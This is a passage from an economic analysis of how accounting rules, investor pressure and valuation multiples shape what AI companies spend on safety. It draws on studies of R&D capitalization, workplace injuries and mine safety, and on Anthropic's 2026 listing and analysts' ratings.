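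Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public in the US since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of shares, which usually leaves founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap could exist because founders in control are protected from short-term pressure, or because founders with the best companies can demand control. Jensen would add that managers whom shareholders can't remove are also free to waste money.

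#### Public benefit status

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against other people's, which gives directors a legal defence if they accept lower profit for the sake of safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could discount the shares because of this status. A discount would lower the share price, but managers' incentive to cut spending depends on how much the price changes with each dollar of reported profit. Public benefit status therefore weakens that incentive only if it leads managers to give less weight to the share price.

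#### Scarce compute

When a company gives its safety team chips it already pays for, the effect on current profit depends on how it would otherwise have used them. If it would have used them for capabilities research, profit this quarter is the same, and Stein's argument gives managers no reason to refuse the safety team's request.

A safety experiment reduces revenue if it uses chips that would otherwise have served customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that a company short of capacity has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1 and customers would pay $2 for it. Using that hour for a safety experiment instead reduces profit by $2, and investors can't tell whether the sale was lost to the experiment or to weak demand. Even if the company could capitalize the experiment's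 $1 cost, it would still report $2 less revenue.

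## Evidence from research budgets and workplace safety

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether accounting rules change what AI companies spend on safety. A test would need comparable figures on safety spending from several companies over several years, and AI companies don't publish them. The closest evidence comes from other industries, where researchers have studied what happened to research budgets when countries changed the rules for recording them, and whether workers get hurt more often at companies that are straining to meet profit forecasts.

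### The disputed effect of the 1974 rule

The 1974 rule that made American companies expense research looks like a natural experiment. Companies that had capitalized research had to change their accounting, while companies that already expensed it did not. Some managers in the first group had told FASB that they would cut research if the rule passed.

*The Economic-Effects of Involuntary Uniformity in the Financial-Reporting* (Horwitz and Kolodny, 1980) compared 43 companies that had to switch from capitalizing research costs to expensing them with similar companies that didn't. Research as a share of sales fell by about 1.5 percentage points at the companies that switched and rose by about one point at the others. But *Accounting for Research and Development Costs* (Dukes, Dyckman and Elliott, 1980) found no significant effect when it compared 23 companies that had capitalized research costs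 with 24 that had expensed them. With so few companies, the study could easily have missed a real cut in research spending.

Elliott and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results in 1984. Research did decline at companies that had capitalized it, but at some of them the decline began before the rule. The capitalizers had also been less profitable before the rule, which came out during a recession, so weak business could explain the cuts. The data were also poor, because companies had no common definition of research and capitalizers often reported their amortization without reporting what they had spent. The American episode is therefore weak evidence on whether the rule reduced research.

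### What managers admit, and who owns the shares

In 2005 Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal published a survey of more than 400 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even at a small cost to the company's value.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and an executive who would cancel an advertising campaign might protect research. Still, a striking number of people admitted to something shareholders would dislike. Some safety work resembles maintenance, since a company can postpone it for a quarter without visible effect.

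Bushee (1998) studied decisions by US companies that could reach an earnings target only by cutting research, and asked whether their shareholders made a difference. Companies with a high share of institutional investors, such as pension funds, were less likely to make the cut. But companies owned largely by "transient" institutions, which trade often and hold many small stakes, were more likely to make it.

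Investors choose their companies, so some transient owners may have bought shares in businesses that were already inclined to cut spending. But if ownership matters, two AI companies with the same accounts could face very different pressure. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, too short a time to know what kind of investor will hold them.

### When British companies had to capitalize

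Britain provides a better test of the accounting itself. British companies could choose whether to capitalize development costs until 2005, when international rules began to require it for work that met the criteria. Many companies that had expensed these costs now had to capitalize them, while those that already capitalized continued to do so. Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin (2021), in *Capitalization vs Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures*, followed 82 companies that switched and 18 that already capitalized for four years under each set of rules. They weighted the 18 so that the two groups matched on average in size, age, debt and research intensity.

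Before the change, research spending grew at similar rates among switchers and capitalizers. In the year of the switch, the switchers' growth rate rose by 28 percentage points more than the capitalizers' did. If a capitalizer's spending rose from 100 to 110 that year, a comparable switcher's would have risen from 100 to 138. The growth rates then became similar again, which suggests that the switchers kept their higher level of spending.

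Companies that switched increased their research spending more than those that continued to expense it, and companies that had to switch early increased it more than those that could wait. The increase was larger at companies with high market values relative to their book values, which suggests that investors expected them to grow, and deferring costs raises profit most at growing companies. The switchers' administrative expenses did not fall, so these companies probably hadn't relabelled other costs as research.

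Bonus plans are one possible explanation. About 80% of the switchers on the London Stock Exchange's main market tied annual bonuses to a profit measure, and no switcher reported adjusting its measure for the new treatment of research. After the switch, a manager could therefore approve more development work and lose less of the bonus than before. Bonuses may be only part of the explanation, because the researchers also found signs that investors knew more about the switchers afterwards and that the switchers directed research money better.

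The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because an increase of 28 points is surprisingly large for a change that did not affect cash. The main comparison relies on only 18 capitalizers, and the result is sensitive to a few companies with extreme growth. If the researchers do not cap the highest 2.5% of values, the result is not always significant on all three of their measures. The companies had also chosen their original accounting treatment, so the groups may have differed in ways that weighting cannot correct.

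#### Cutting the accounts instead of the work

A second British study examines the incentive to cut research. Suppose a company earns 100 before research costs and spent 120 on research last year. If it expenses all of its research and spends 120 again, it reports a loss of 20. It can avoid that loss by cutting research spending by 20. If it capitalizes half of its research, the same cut raises this year's profit by only about 10, so cutting is a less effective way to meet a profit target.

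*R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) compared 134 companies that switched their accounting method for research with 141 that expensed it throughout. The study identified the years in which a company could reach a target only by cutting research spending from the previous year's level, and counted how often companies made the cut.

| Target and type of company | Share that cut research, old rules | Share that cut research, new rules |
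|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loss, switchers | 61% | 33% |
| Avoiding a loss, always expensed | 53% | 46% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts, switchers | 63% | 40% |
| Meeting analysts' forecasts, always expensed | 50% | 62% |

The switchers became much less likely to cut research spending, while neither change among the other companies was clearly distinguishable from chance. But switchers that needed to avoid a loss still reduced their research *expense* 56% of the time, compared with 61% before, by capitalizing a larger share of what they spent. Managers still faced pressure to meet the target and relieved it by adjusting the accounts, which protected the research but made profit less reliable.

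The two groups came from different industries. Computing and semiconductor companies made up 43% of the switchers, and medical companies 30% of the others. Drug companies may cut research for reasons of their own, such as a failed trial. The researchers controlled for industry but could not assign companies to a treatment at random.

#### Which companies the British result fits

Many British companies had chosen to expense, even though capitalizing could make profit look better. A former senior technical partner at the accounting firm PwC told Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin that investors saw capitalization as a sign of weakness, because a company with good, stable earnings did not need it. Voluntary changes between 1990 and 2004 fit this account. The median company's profit had been rising among 38 companies that moved to expensing and falling among 25 that moved to capitalizing.

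The same stigma might help explain why Zhipu and MiniMax capitalize so little, although international rules formally give them less choice. It also suggests that an optional right to capitalize safety spending would have little effect on strong companies, because they would decline to use it.

Even a mandatory capitalization rule applies only to spending that meets its criteria. In the British data, 167 companies never began capitalizing under the international rules, either because they did only research or because their development work did not qualify. Many healthcare companies said their results were too uncertain. AI developers resemble these companies more than those that began capitalizing, so a similar rule would probably change their behaviour much less.

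The closest study to the American AI industry is by Dinh, Sidhu and Yu (2019). They compared US software companies, which capitalize some development costs, with other US technology companies, which expense all their research. When managers had short-term reasons to cut research spending, the software companies were less likely to underinvest. This agrees with the British results, but software companies differ from other technology companies in many ways besides accounting.

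### Japan's ban on capitalizing research

Japan moved in the opposite direction. A rule announced in 1997 and effective from 2000 required every company to expense research costs. Before then, Japan had no formal standard for these costs, and about 11% of the companies in one large sample capitalized at least some of them. The working paper *R&D Accounting and Innovation Signaling* (Motohashi, Takada and Tseng, 2025) uses patents to trace the rule's effect on 1,916 listed companies, comparing those that had to stop capitalizing with those that had always expensed.

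The first group's patents increased in number but declined moderately in quality, which the researchers judge partly by how often later patents cite them. The increase suggests that expensing did not simply discourage research. Motohashi and colleagues think that capitalization had worked as a signal of quality to shareholders. A company that recorded a project as an asset risked an embarrassing write-down if the project failed, so weaker companies capitalized only their best projects. Once companies could no longer send this signal, they had less reason to favour quality over volume.

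Patents measure what research produces rather than what it costs, so this result doesn't contradict the British one. The companies that had capitalized were a small and financially weaker minority, and Japan's banking crisis struck after the rule was announced but before it took effect. If the explanation is right, AI safety may have the same problem, because a company that can't show outsiders which of its safety work is good may find it easier to publish a lot of it.

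### Keeping a failing project alive

Capitalization can also cause waste. Suppose a company carries a safety filter on its balance sheet at 80, and attackers have learned to get around it. Repairs would cost 20 and probably bring benefits of only 5, so the company should retire the filter. But retiring it means writing off 80, which the company would not have to do if it had expensed the work. The manager who approved the project would have to explain that loss, and can delay doing so by spending the 20 on repairs.

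Seybert (2010), in *R&D Capitalization and Reputation-Driven Real Earnings Management*, tested this in an experiment with MBA students who played managers. The students were more willing to continue a failing research project if the company had capitalized its cost. They had nothing at stake, however, and a real manager would have to deal with colleagues, auditors and a budget committee.

The article originally included a survey of experienced executives, but Seybert retracted that part because of concerns about the source of the data. A later replication, *Experienced Executives' Views of the Effects of R&D Capitalization*, put the questions to 79 executives. They expected that when a company capitalized research, a manager would be more likely to continue a failing project and would suffer more damage to their reputation for abandoning it. The replication supports the retracted survey's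 conclusion, but it still records executives' beliefs about managers rather than managers' actual behavior.

The Japanese figures suggest that companies often write off research assets. Nearly all the companies that capitalized research assumed the assets would last five years, but impairments averaging about 28% a year implied an effective life closer to 3.6 years. Motohashi and colleagues consider the threat of a write-down useful because it lets shareholders check on progress. The same threat could therefore discourage managers from recording bad projects as assets and from ending those already recorded.

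Continuing a safety project too long can do more damage than the wasted money typical of other products, because other people rely on the tool. If a company keeps an outdated filter in service to avoid a write-off, product teams may release a model because they assume the filter works. The danger is small while companies capitalize so little safety work, but any rule that put more of that work on the balance sheet would increase it.

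### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Research budgets are at best a stand-in for safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied workplace injuries using records that US employers had to file with the federal workplace-safety agency between 2002 and 2011. Their data cover 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces. Caskey and Ozel reasoned that a company had probably strained to meet analysts' earnings forecasts if it matched them exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share.

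UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median injury rate of 4.24 per 100 employees at workplaces owned by these companies, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. Caskey and Ozel's own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), puts the difference at roughly 12%.

They found two likely explanations for the link between meeting forecasts and injuries. At companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending was unusually low, which fits cuts to training and supervision. Injuries were also higher where each employee produced more, which fits faster work or longer hours. Like AI companies, these companies had no separate line for safety in their accounts, so the researchers had to infer cuts from a much broader category of spending.

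The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise an employer's insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, for which a poor safety record can disqualify a bidder. In all three settings, unions, insurers or government customers make the company notice injuries sooner or pay more for them.

Meeting a forecast narrowly doesn't prove that managers cut corners. A surge in orders could keep a factory busy, raise its injury rate and lift profit to the forecast without any decision about safety. Caskey and Ozel's results support the idea that managers give up safety to protect reported profit. But because they did not compare expensing with capitalizing, their results can't show that a different treatment of safety costs would stop this. A different treatment would also do nothing about overwork. In an AI company, the equivalent of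 a faster production line might be a shorter testing period before a release.

Later researchers have found similar patterns in other kinds of harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes one study in which companies that just met forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally, and another in which companies within reach of their forecasts released 15% more toxic material. But analysts' attention may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal oversight is weak. These findings are compatible, since managers can be tempted to cut corners to meet an analyst's forecast, and the same analyst can question them about accidents.

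#### Rare dangers in coal mines

Ordinary injuries are weak evidence about disasters, which matter more for AI. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, provide more relevant evidence from 4,257 American coal mines. They compared individual mines before and after they passed from private owners to companies listed on a stock exchange.

Safety violations rose after a mine became part of a listed company, mainly because those that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%. Gilje and Wittry found no evidence that listed companies took more of the most obvious risks, but deaths still rose fourfold relative to the sample average. Coal output per hour of mining work rose by 13.2%, which Gilje and Wittry estimate would add about $3.19 million to an average mine's yearly profit if wages and hours stayed the same.

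The whole effect occurred in years when coal prices were falling. In such years, shareholders have the most trouble telling bad luck from bad management, so managers have the most to gain from good figures. This resembles Stein's model, in which managers cut spending that investors can't see. However, a mine's new owner may bring other changes, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners in the data were ever listed. Listing also changes much more than the attention paid to profit, so the study can't isolate the role of accounting.

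### Moving mine-safety records into financial reports

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed what mining companies disclose about safety but not how they account for safety costs. It requires those that report to the SEC to include their safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. These companies must also file a special notice when an inspector finds an imminent danger. Inspectors' records were already on a government website, so the law mainly moved public information to a place where investors would see it.

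*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to the disclosure mandate with mines whose owners were not. The sample included 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At the mines covered by the mandate, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Companies report their own injuries and might have begun to omit some, but inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in both suggests that the mines became safer.

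Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity relative to mines outside the law. Stricter enforcement seems to have reduced productivity more. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) reports that coal mines cited for a "flagrant" violation, which carries a heavy fine, had 20% fewer injuries afterwards, but their productivity fell by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Mines with flagrant violations are an unusual group, so the two productivity losses aren't directly comparable.

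The timing of the disclosure law is its main weakness as an experiment. Congress passed it in July 2010, about three months after an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company. Comparing listed with unlisted owners removes the effect of any tightening that affected all mines after the disaster, but inspectors, journalists and shareholders may have put more pressure on listed companies.

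Gilje and Wittry found that listed owners ran more dangerous mines, while Christensen and colleagues found that disclosure made listed owners' mines safer. Both can be true, because a stock-market listing may push managers to take risks that investors can't see, and disclosure may reduce that incentive by making the risks visible.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Injuries suit this kind of research because there are many of them and each happens at a known workplace. Serious AI accidents may be too rare to study in the same way. If ten companies each faced a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, and budget cuts raised that chance to 1.5%, the cuts would cause one extra accident every 20 years on average. Researchers could not detect that increase from accident records, and managers would not see it in a quarterly report.

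Responsibility is also easier to establish in a mine. If someone uses one company's model to write malicious software and another's to find victims, it is unclear how much of the damage belongs in each company's record. Gilje and Wittry count violations as well as accidents, which suggests a partial way around both difficulties. In AI, a violation might be an evaluation that a company skipped or shortened before a release, but somebody outside the company would first have to decide which evaluations it should have run. AI has nothing comparable to coal mining's standardized records of violations, injuries and deaths, which go back almost four decades.

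Workplace injuries and AI harms also affect different people. An injured miner works for the company, which may then face higher insurance premiums, trouble recruiting and a strike. Caskey and Ozel found that profit pressure was less strongly linked to injuries where employers faced more of these costs. Many of the people an AI system could harm have no connection to its developer, so the pressure to cut spending on protecting them may be stronger than the injury figures suggest. The pressure is probably weaker for failures that business customers notice quickly, such as a model leaking their data, because those customers can leave.

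When Congress passed the mining law, government inspectors were already counting citations by a common method, so Congress only had to move them into financial reports. AI companies have no common method for producing their safety figures, so moving those figures into an annual report would make them more prominent but not more reliable.

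## How investors value safety spending

Investors can estimate the value of a safety dataset even when accounting rules keep it off the balance sheet. Analysts have long made such estimates for research in general, but safety is harder to value because AI companies publish so little about it.

### Rebuilding an asset that the accounts omit

Economists rebuild the missing asset from past spending. They treat each year's spending as an addition to a stock that loses a fixed share of its value every year:

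K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t − 1) + spending(t)

Here K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, and δ is the yearly depreciation rate. If a company spends 100, 200 and 400 on safety in its first three years, the stock reaches 589 at 30% depreciation and 444 at 80%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Stock at 30% depreciation | 100 | 270 | 589 |
| Stock at 80% depreciation | 100 | 220 | 444 |
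| Increase in profit at 30% | 100 | 170 | 319 |
| Increase in profit at 80% | 100 | 120 | 224 |

The last two rows show how an analyst would correct reported profit by adding back the year's spending and subtracting depreciation on the earlier stock.

Nobody knows the right depreciation rate for safety work. A filter that attackers get around within months might lose 80% of its value in a year, while a program that runs tests could keep its value much longer. The rate makes little difference while spending is doubling, because most of the stock is new. If the company instead spent 100 every year, the stock would settle at 100 ÷ δ, which is 333 at a 30% rate and 125 at an 80% rate.

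Peters and Taylor (2017), in *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation*, applied this method to US companies in general. They counted all research spending as investment, with depreciation rates that varied by industry. They also counted 30% of selling and administrative costs, to cover assets such as brands and staff skills, and assumed that these assets lose 20% of their value a year. Companies' investment followed the ratio of market value to total capital more closely than it followed the usual ratio, which leaves out the assets estimated from this spending.

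The 30% share was an assumption, so Ewens, Peters and Wang looked for evidence in acquisition prices. They took the acquired companies' past spending and chose the depreciation rates and spending shares that best reproduced the values buyers had recorded for intangible assets and goodwill. They also allowed for companies that failed, since a sample of only successful sales would make research look too durable. They estimated that research at high-technology companies depreciates by more than 40% a year.

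The same approach could in theory show how long safety tools last, but acquired companies rarely published what they had spent on each tool. Even with that information, the formula would give a useless dataset and an excellent one the same value if they cost the same.

### Whether share prices reflect expensed research

If investors already allow for research that companies expense, they would learn little from seeing it capitalized. Lev and Sougiannis tested this in 1996. They estimated that research added to operating profit for roughly five to nine years, depending on the industry, and restated companies' profits and assets accordingly. The restated figures helped explain share prices, so investors were evidently looking beyond the reported ones. But shares in companies with a lot of research capital also earned unusually high returns later, which suggested that investors had either undervalued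 them or demanded extra return for their risk.

In 2001 Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis found that companies that did research had about the same average returns as companies that did none, which is good evidence that expensing does not mislead investors across the board. The exception was companies whose research spending was high relative to their market value, usually because their share prices had fallen. Their shares later beat comparable shares by around six percentage points a year, and the researchers concluded that investors had been too pessimistic about the companies.

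Other researchers think these returns are a reward for risk. Li (2011) found the pattern mainly among companies short of money, which may have to abandon projects halfway. Hou and colleagues (2022) found it in many countries, but it was no stronger where investor sentiment was more likely to distort prices. By contrast, Eberhart, Maxwell and Siddique (2004) found that share prices responded too slowly to large, unexpected increases in research. Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2013) found that investors paid too little attention to whether a company's earlier research had raised its sales.

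This dispute matters less to a manager than to a fund that wants to profit from it. A company with a depressed share price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, whether investors are mistaken or reasonably afraid.

When a company slows the growth of spending that it expenses, its profit rises for a while, even if the business has not improved. Penman and Zhang (2002) found that share prices did not fully allow for this, although investors could see total research spending in the accounts. Investors would be more likely to miss a slowdown in safety spending, because no company reports safety spending separately.

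### What a revenue multiple rewards

Investors paid $83 a share in Anthropic's offering (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The price was above the planned range, although Anthropic had reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of that loss came from the accounting for its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Investors evidently ignored this accounting charge when they could see what caused it, but they can't make the same correction for safety costs that they can't see.

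Anthropic has too little profit for a price-to-earnings ratio to mean much, so investors often compare its value with its revenue. The result depends on which revenue figure they use. The forecasts in the table are from Goldman Sachs, as reported in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026).

| Revenue measure | Revenue ($ billion) | $1.5 trillion as a multiple |
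|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 | 52 | 29 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | 68 | 22 |
| Annualized revenue around the listing | 80 | 19 |
| Forecast for 2027 | 136 | 11 |

Annualized revenue extrapolates a company's latest sales to a full year. Rolfes (2026) pointed out before the listing, in PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, that at a fast-growing company this figure is much higher than the revenue in the accounts. In June he put Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at 20.5 times annualized revenue, but at 22 to 28 times the revenue the company was likely to report for the year.

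An investor who values a company on a multiple of revenue has no reason to care whether it expenses or capitalizes a safety dataset, because the choice doesn't change revenue. In the first section's example, the firm had revenue of 1,000 and a first-year profit of 180 or 260, depending on the treatment. At four times revenue, the firm is worth 4,000 under both treatments. At 20 times profit, it would be worth 3,600 or 5,200, unless the investor corrected for the accounting. The treatment is therefore likely to matter more once investors start valuing AI companies on their profits.

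#### Lost revenue and extra costs

At a valuation of 19 times revenue, permanently losing $1 billion of annual revenue would reduce Anthropic's value by about $19 billion, while a one-time $1 billion safety programme would reduce it by about $1 billion before tax. On these figures, managers who care about the share price should worry far more about losing customers than about one-time safety spending, such as buying a dataset.

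The multiple of 19 is an average, so the revenue at stake may be worth more or less. A customer whose use is growing quickly is worth more than one who is about to leave. The multiple also moves with the share price. Anthropic's shares have traded as high as $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and as low as $73.85, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). At these prices, which were less than two weeks apart, the company was worth about 26 and 17 times annualized revenue of $80 billion.

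The comparison with a one-time cost also understates how much safety spending reduces a company's value, because much of that spending recurs. Rolfes expects a company like Anthropic eventually to turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment. If safety spending permanently rose by one percentage point of revenue, that cash flow would fall by about 3%, ignoring tax. The company's value would fall by the same proportion, or roughly $46 billion, though the extra spending would start at only $0.8 billion a year.

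A permanent safety cost that grows with revenue reduces profit more than losing the same amount of revenue, because when a customer leaves, the company also stops paying for the computing that customer used. Investors therefore have more reason to worry about monitors and filters that run on every request than about a test suite that the company builds once.

These running costs could already be large enough to affect a valuation. By subtracting compute costs from revenue, Rolfes estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 42% in the third quarter. He considered 40% the minimum needed to justify the June valuation. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company used 4% of its compute for safety classifiers. The same share of Anthropic's compute would cost 2.3% of revenue, about the gap between its estimated margin and that minimum. But Rolfes counted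 the cost of training models as a cost of serving customers, so the true margin is probably higher.

### What a release delay costs

A delay can cost little or a great deal, depending on whether customers wait. The table is based on a hypothetical six-week delay to a model that would add 10% to annualized revenue of $80 billion. The last row uses Rolfes's discount rate of 12%.

| What the delay does | Cost ($ billion) | Share of a $1.5 trillion value |
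|---|---|---|
| Postpones the extra revenue by six weeks | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| Drives away customers worth 1% of revenue, for good | 15 | 1.0% |
| Postpones all the company's future profits by six weeks | 20 | 1.3% |

The first cost is small because the company still gets the revenue, only later. The second depends on what rivals release in the meantime, so it would be much smaller if they had to wait too. A company can therefore want to delay a release for safety but be unwilling to do so unless its rivals also delay.

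On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wants the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Moving existing staff adds little to total expenses, so it may barely show in the accounts.

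The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, adding more than $100 billion to the company's value. That is several times the largest cost in the table, so the delay clearly didn't frighten investors. But this doesn't show that they were paying for safety, because Amodei published proposals for regulating AI in the same post, and investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement from the company. Nolan adds that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Investors who believed the rumours may have bought the shares because Anthropic's models seemed more capable than they had thought.

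MarketWatch quotes Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, who expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless the delays grew longer. He thought investors already expected short delays from Anthropic. If he is right, the company's record gives it some freedom to delay that a developer with no such history might lack. His view also fits the first row of the table, in which customers wait.

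The same arithmetic favours safety work that attracts customers. A one-time programme costing $1 billion pays for itself in market value if it brings in about $53 million of lasting annual revenue, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's total. Even investors with no interest in safety for its own sake should welcome such a programme, though the company would have to persuade them that customers came because of it.

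### How safety could enter a valuation

Safety could also raise a company's value in ways other than attracting customers. The table calculates several of these effects for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The changes are hypothetical and show the scale of each effect. Recurring benefits are valued using a 12% discount rate and 3% growth, as Rolfes does for the long run.

| Route | Assumed change | Effect on value ($ billion) |
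|---|---|---|
| Sales or retention | 1% more lasting revenue | 15 |
| Fewer incidents | Yearly chance of losing 10% of value falls by one percentage point | 17 |
| Insurance | Premiums fall by $50 million a year | 0.6 |
| Regulation | Company avoids one fine of 7% of annual revenue | 5.6 |
| Cost of capital | Investors accept a return half a point lower | 88 |

#### Sales and retention

Citizens Bank provides the most direct support for the sales route. According to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026), the bank's analyst Patrick Walravens lists safety built into model development and the ability to run Claude on four kinds of chip among Anthropic's main strengths. He also lists unexpected model behaviour as a risk. The summary gives no separate value for either safety or this risk, so readers can't tell how much of his $125 price target depends on safety.

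Rolfes estimates that Anthropic's existing customers spend about 40% more after a year, and attributes their loyalty partly to how deeply they have built Claude into their programming and compliance systems. Those compliance systems may well include safety checks. But customers who find it hard to switch will probably stay even if safety gets somewhat worse, which weakens the company's incentive to maintain safety.

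#### Incidents and insurance

Avoiding incidents could be worth a great deal to shareholders, but no more than the value of their shares, which is the most they can lose. Once an accident has bankrupted the company, any further damage falls on other people. A developer worth $50 billion and one worth $1.5 trillion could cause the same $500 billion of harm, but the smaller one's shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it. Share prices are therefore least useful for judging the largest accidents, which worry safety researchers most.

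Insurance could turn some of the risk of an accident into a yearly premium. If insurers charged safer developers less, investors could value the saving like any other. But insurers would need to be able to tell safe developers from unsafe ones, and they have few past accidents from which to calculate premiums.

#### Regulation

The 7% fine in the table is the European Union's maximum for prohibited uses of AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) argues that public authorities could use such penalties to make harm to outsiders a financial risk for companies. But the maximum fine would equal only 0.4% of Anthropic's value at the offer price. If a government barred the company from a market worth 7% of its revenue, that would cost it about $105 billion, because it would lose the revenue every year. Investors should therefore care more about rules that control access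 to customers than about fines.

#### Cost of capital

Investors who see a company as riskier demand a higher expected return, which lowers the price they will pay today. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) measures how much companies and analysts discussed AI on conference calls. It argues that uncertainty about AI regulation exposes companies to more political risk and raises their expected returns, while growth opportunities from AI lower those returns. If safety work reduced regulatory uncertainty, it could make capital cheaper.

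The evidence does not show that investors demand a higher return for bearing safety risk itself. Yanhui Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by type of AI risk and tested whether shares more sensitive to each type of news earned different returns. Only the misinformation category had a reliable effect. Shares most sensitive to it beat the least sensitive by about half a percentage point a month, after adjusting for common risk factors. The biggest spikes in that category came from news about AI laws and government policy, so Shen thinks it mostly measures how clear policy is.

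Shen could not test the category for AI system safety and failures because no topic in the articles matched it closely enough. She had expected the category to matter little, because a fault in one company's system mainly affects that company. Investors can protect themselves from such faults by owning shares in many companies, so they don't need extra return for the risk. The faulty company's share price can still fall, because investors expect it to earn less.

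### What analysts say

Analysts began rating Anthropic's shares soon after it listed. MarketWatch counted at least a dozen buy ratings, three neutral ratings and no sell ratings. The analysts' arguments are mostly about growth.

| Firm | Price target | Main reasons reported |
|---|---|---|
| Melius | $155 | Customers use the models more, while costs per task fall |
| Needham | $150 | Demand for coding agents |
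| Canaccord Genuity | $135 | Potential as a business technology company |
| Citizens | $125 | Founders still in place, safety in development, a large market |
| Wedbush | $120 | A vast market at an early stage |

News reports of these notes don't mention any estimate of how much safety costs or adds to revenue. Analysts may discuss these figures in the full notes, which they write for clients. In these reports, Citizens is the only one of the five firms in the table that gives safety as a reason to buy the shares.

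Melius's forecast for Anthropic gives managers a reason to keep safety research small. According to 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*, the firm expects growth to come partly from a fall in research spending, which includes most safety research, as a share of revenue. If investors adopt this measure, a company that increases safety research as fast as revenue will have to shrink its other research relative to revenue to meet their expectations. Capitalizing or cutting safety research would also lower the ratio.

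Melius also expects Anthropic to earn more than $5 a share in the long run. Melius's price target is 31 times that amount, so analysts are already thinking about profit as well as revenue. An investor who carelessly applied the same multiple to a one-time safety cost of $1 billion would take $31 billion off the company's value instead of $1 billion. The accounting treatment would matter if investors made mistakes like this.

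Rolfes scores AI companies on capital efficiency, revenue quality, access to compute, governance and competitive position, but has no separate category for safety. He treats Anthropic's legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns mainly as an uncertainty about the company's structure. Under this system, doubling a company's safety team would change its score only if revenue, costs or governance also changed.

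The doubters quoted in the press don't ask about safety costs either. Chittum reports that Ken Mahoney, who runs an asset management firm, worries most about infrastructure costs. He cites an estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its commitments. Safety spending is tiny by comparison, which may protect it from investors looking for savings.

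### What share prices show

Analysts have little reason to dwell on safety in notes to clients, but share prices might still fall after an AI system causes harm. Researchers test this with event studies. For each day around the event, they estimate the return a share would normally have had given the market's movement, and subtract it from the actual return. The sum of these differences is the cumulative abnormal return.

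Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied AI incidents at five US financial companies. The companies' average abnormal return was −21.04%, and the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, a single collapse could produce most of the −21.04% average. The companies had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others, and poor finances may have made both incidents and large price falls more likely. All five used AI in financial services, so their losses are weak evidence of what a model developer would lose.

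Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices respond less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have lowered the price in advance, or they may trust companies that are candid. Either way, managers have some reason to disclose a risk before it causes harm, though not necessarily to spend money on reducing it.

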